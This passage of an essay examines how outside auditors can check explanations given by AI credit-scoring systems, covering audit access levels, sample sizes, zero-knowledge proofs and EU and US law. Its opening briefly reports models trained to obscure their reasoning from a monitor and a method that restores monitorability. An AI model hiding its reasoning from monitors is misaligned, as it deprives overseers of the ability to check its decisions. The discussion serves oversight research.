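which is how much the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $A$. The last term is close to Jia and colleagues' measure of sufficiency. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for known reasons: training to shorten it, training to obscure it from a monitor, and further training on artificial documents. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models with undamaged reasoning.

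As with sufficiency, reasoning that only states the answer would earn this reward. The improvement in monitoring suggests that the models learned something more useful, but predicting an unsafe response is easier than finding out why a model refused a loan.

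## What an outside auditor needs, and what the law provides

A refused applicant usually has one decision and one explanation. That isn't enough to verify the explanation, because many different models would have produced the same decision. Suppose an applicant earns 28,000, has missed one payment and lives in a certain postcode. The lender refuses her a loan and writes that her income is below 30,000. The table shows three simple rules that the lender might be using.

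| | Income rule | Postcode rule | Missed-payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application as submitted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income raised to 35,000 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Different postcode | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| No missed payment | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

The letter is true only under the income rule, but the applicant sees only the first row, where the rules agree.

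With more factors, there are far more possible rules. Five yes-or-no factors make 32 possible applications, and a rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. One refusal eliminates half of them. Of the 2.1 billion that remain, 32,768 ignore the postcode and the rest use it for at least some applicants. Each further decision on a different application halves the number again, so an auditor can narrow down the rules only by seeing more decisions.

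### What makes checking possible

The auditor needs those decisions to come from the exact system that refused the applicant. For a language model, that system includes the instructions the lender wrote for it and any software that filters its inputs or outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can't study such filters separately from the model. Providers also update models, sometimes under the same name, so a lender that wants an auditor to be able to check its March decisions in June has to keep the March version or make sure the provider does.

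The auditor also needs the full input, which may include a credit bureau's file or bank records that the system added to the application form. If the bureau's file is missing, a rerun may give a different decision for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

If the system reasons in writing, the auditor needs the raw chain of thought. When a summary doesn't mention the postcode, the reasoning may not have mentioned it either, or the summariser may have dropped it. As Palod and colleagues noted, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users only a summary, so a lender that rents a model from one of them may have no raw reasoning to hand over. Someone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can record all of its reasoning. Selected evaluators sometimes get more access than the public does, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra.

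Finally, the auditor needs permission to submit altered cases, and to submit each one several times if the outputs vary. Suppose a language model refuses a certain application in 90% of runs. Two runs on identical copies will then disagree 18% of the time, so if the decision changes once when the postcode is altered, that is weak evidence that the postcode mattered. If the model refuses 45 times out of 50 with the original postcode and 20 times out of 50 with another, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even then, the applicant's refusal was only one of the possible outcomes. Recording the random seed can help to reproduce the run that led to it, but large models on shared hardware may still give slightly different results.

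### How many cases to test

An auditor who wants to know whether a factor matters in general can change it in many applications and count how many decisions change. If the true rate of change is $p$, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none in 300, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

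The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is $3/n$.

| Cases tested, with no decision changed | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 1,000 changed decisions at a lender that handles 100,000 applications a year. If one of the 300 decisions does change, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

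The limit holds only for cases like those sampled. If just 15 of the 300 applicants are under 25, the limit for that group is 18%. The auditor also has to choose the cases, because an operator could pick applicants whose finances are so strong or so weak that no postcode would change the decision.

Suppose 5% of applicants are near the cutoff, and changing the postcode alters the decision for one in ten of them and for nobody else. The change would affect 0.5% of all applicants, and a random sample of 300 would miss the effect 22% of the time. A sample of 300 applicants near the cutoff would contain about 30 changed decisions. This second sample is much better for finding out whether the postcode matters, but its result describes only borderline applicants.

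These calculations assume that the same application always gets the same decision. If it doesn't, the auditor has to allow for decisions that change by chance, as in a hint test. The auditor may need fewer cases if the system also returns its score.

### Whether black-box access is enough

All these tests need only black-box access and good records. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and distinguish several kinds of access. The last column of the table applies these kinds to the loan.

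| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for submitted cases | See whether the postcode changes the decision |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Measure how far the postcode moves a language model towards "refuse" |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, but no copy of its parameters | Look for the postcode's influence inside the model |
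| White-box | The whole model | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Find out why the model learned to use the postcode |

Their main argument is that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. The limit of 1%, for example, holds only if future applications resemble the sample. If a hidden rule affects one application in a million, 20,000 random queries have only a 2% chance of triggering it. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, which is usually much more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether behaviour the developer tried to remove comes back.

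Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander. The argument is good in principle, but a weak classifier can miss information that a better one would find, as Boppana and colleagues' linear probes did. The method also can't show whether a model uses a postcode, because a model can represent a postcode without using it.

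According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, black-box access also lets an auditor inspect a system prospectively, works for any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. In a dispute about whether a postcode changed decisions, paired applications give the most direct answer, and white-box access adds little unless the effect is rare. Outside-the-box access would help to establish responsibility. Training records might show that loan officers had refused people from that postcode for years, or that the lender's own tests had already found the problem.

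### Secrecy and security

Operators object that access could expose trade secrets and that people could misuse a leaked model. Some also deny that inspecting the system is the best way to check it. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

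Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An operator can let auditors run analyses remotely without letting them download the parameters. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data. Some combinations of internal values would still allow an auditor to reconstruct parameters, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for operators to contest particular requests. Auditors can also work at the operator's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards could follow those in financial auditing, where auditors handle confidential information under contracts, professional standards and rules on conflicts of interest.

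Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they admit that, without legal backing, an operator might not be able to hold auditors to the same precautions as its staff. They also describe designing secure and flexible remote access as an open problem.

The weight these objections deserve depends on the system. A leaked frontier model could cause serious harm, and nobody could recall it. A leaked table of credit points could help competitors and let some applicants manipulate their scores, but those are commercial losses, which confidentiality agreements already cover in other industries.

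### Proving which model an explanation came from

An operator can supply misleading explanations, and an auditor who never sees the model can't easily tell whether the explanations describe the system in use. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's parameters $M$ and a secret random number $r$. The string reveals nothing useful about the model, but the operator can't later pass off a different model as the one used to calculate it.

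When the system refuses an application $x$, the operator gives the applicant the decision $y$, the explanation $e$ and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that anyone can check by computer, and it shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the operator knows some $M$ and $r$ for which

$$c=\text{Commit}(M,r),\qquad y=M(x),\qquad e=E(M,x,s)$$

where $c$ is the published string, $E$ is the agreed explanation method and $s$ stands for any random choices the method makes. A valid proof shows that the committed model produces this decision on this input, and that the explanation is what the agreed method gives for that model. If every applicant and auditor checks against the same $c$, the operator can't test well with one model and refuse people with another. An auditor could also ask for proofs of the decisions on altered cases.

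The proof doesn't show that the explanation method is any good. If the method is SHAP, the proof confirms that income and the guarantor each contributed 0.5, but not whether the lender requires both or only one. If the explanation is a language model's own account, the proof shows that the model wrote it, but not that it is true.

If an explanation method uses randomness, an operator that picks $s$ freely could try many values and keep the explanation it likes best. LIME, for example, relies on randomly altered copies of the case. Taking $s$ from a public source after the operator has committed to the model fixes this. The proof also does not establish that the data in $x$ are accurate or that the model is fair. Creating a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it covers, so the technique suits a small credit model better than a large language model.

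### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

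The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and argued that a trade secret protected the rest. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had supplied nothing further. The score sent to CK also indicated very good credit, even though the assessment used against her had led to a refusal. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge saw clear signs that the information was false.

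That court appointed an expert to say what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list came close to what an auditor would want:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave CK on each factor
- the ranges of data that receive the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule

The last item was meant to let CK check the others. If she had only her own score, an operator could present almost any formula that produced it. A false formula is much less likely to also reproduce a year of other people's scores.

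The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the agency from explaining. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the customer must also understand how the agency used her data.

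The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. She could check this counterfactual explanation by submitting altered cases, but the judgment gives her no right to do so. A briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to have simple explanations ready, partly so that they can avoid disclosing algorithms. That is sensible advice for a company, but an applicant may have no way of testing a simple explanation.

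The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to tell whether it is accurate. Under the ruling, the explanation must describe what the agency actually did, so a false one breaks the law, but CK isn't guaranteed the means to prove it false. The ruling also cites her separate right to check that her personal data are correct. Of the two conflicting results, the agency must explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

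A court or data protection authority can see trade secrets that may be withheld from her. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests case by case and may order full or partial disclosure. The ruling therefore disallows an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judgment presents this procedure as a way to balance interests, but an authority with the formula and inputs can also redo the calculation. The GDPR separately lets authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks. The strongest check on accuracy in European law therefore depends on an authority or court having the time and expertise to carry it out.

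### Scores that another company acts on

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision, rejecting the argument that only the lender decides. As Arthur Cox summarises it, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract.

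Without this ruling, an applicant could find that the lender did not know the formula and the agency had made no decision. The ruling still leaves room for dispute when loan officers consider the score alongside other evidence, because someone has to establish how strongly they relied on the score. An auditor could compare the officers' decisions with the scores. If the officers almost never depart from what the score implies, it would be hard to argue that they exercised independent judgement.

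### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

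The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, provides the explanation. A bank that rents a language model may therefore have to explain a system it can't inspect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR overshadows it.

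The original starting date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. The EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

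According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendments did not change its date, and formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it may be of little use yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. Under another amended article, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this exempts a lender's present system from Article 86, possibly for years. A court might read these provisions more generously, but an applicant refused in 2026 has a safer claim under the GDPR.

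The postponed rules also include the duty to build high-risk systems that log events automatically. An auditor would need these logs to reconstruct a decision. Bodies that enforce equality law can go through the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, to obtain documentation created under it. That power is less useful until the duties to create the documentation begin, although these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

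The amendments strengthen the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models. It can appoint independent auditors and order an operator to preserve data, give access to a system and explain it. Operators that resist an inspection or fail to supply information it has formally ordered face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. But these powers mainly cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise a bank that uses its own credit model or rents someone else's language model.

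### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a loan officer or software refused the application, so it avoids the European dispute about what counts as automated. But it doesn't give applicants a right to examine the model or have it tested on altered applications.

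The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it took the position that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to choose reasons from a sample form unless those were the actual reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

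The withdrawal changed neither the Act nor Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complicated models. A lender that can't identify its model's principal reasons therefore still breaks the law if it refuses credit without giving them. But the withdrawal does make federal enforcement on the terms of the circulars less likely. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, where a judge may find the reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.
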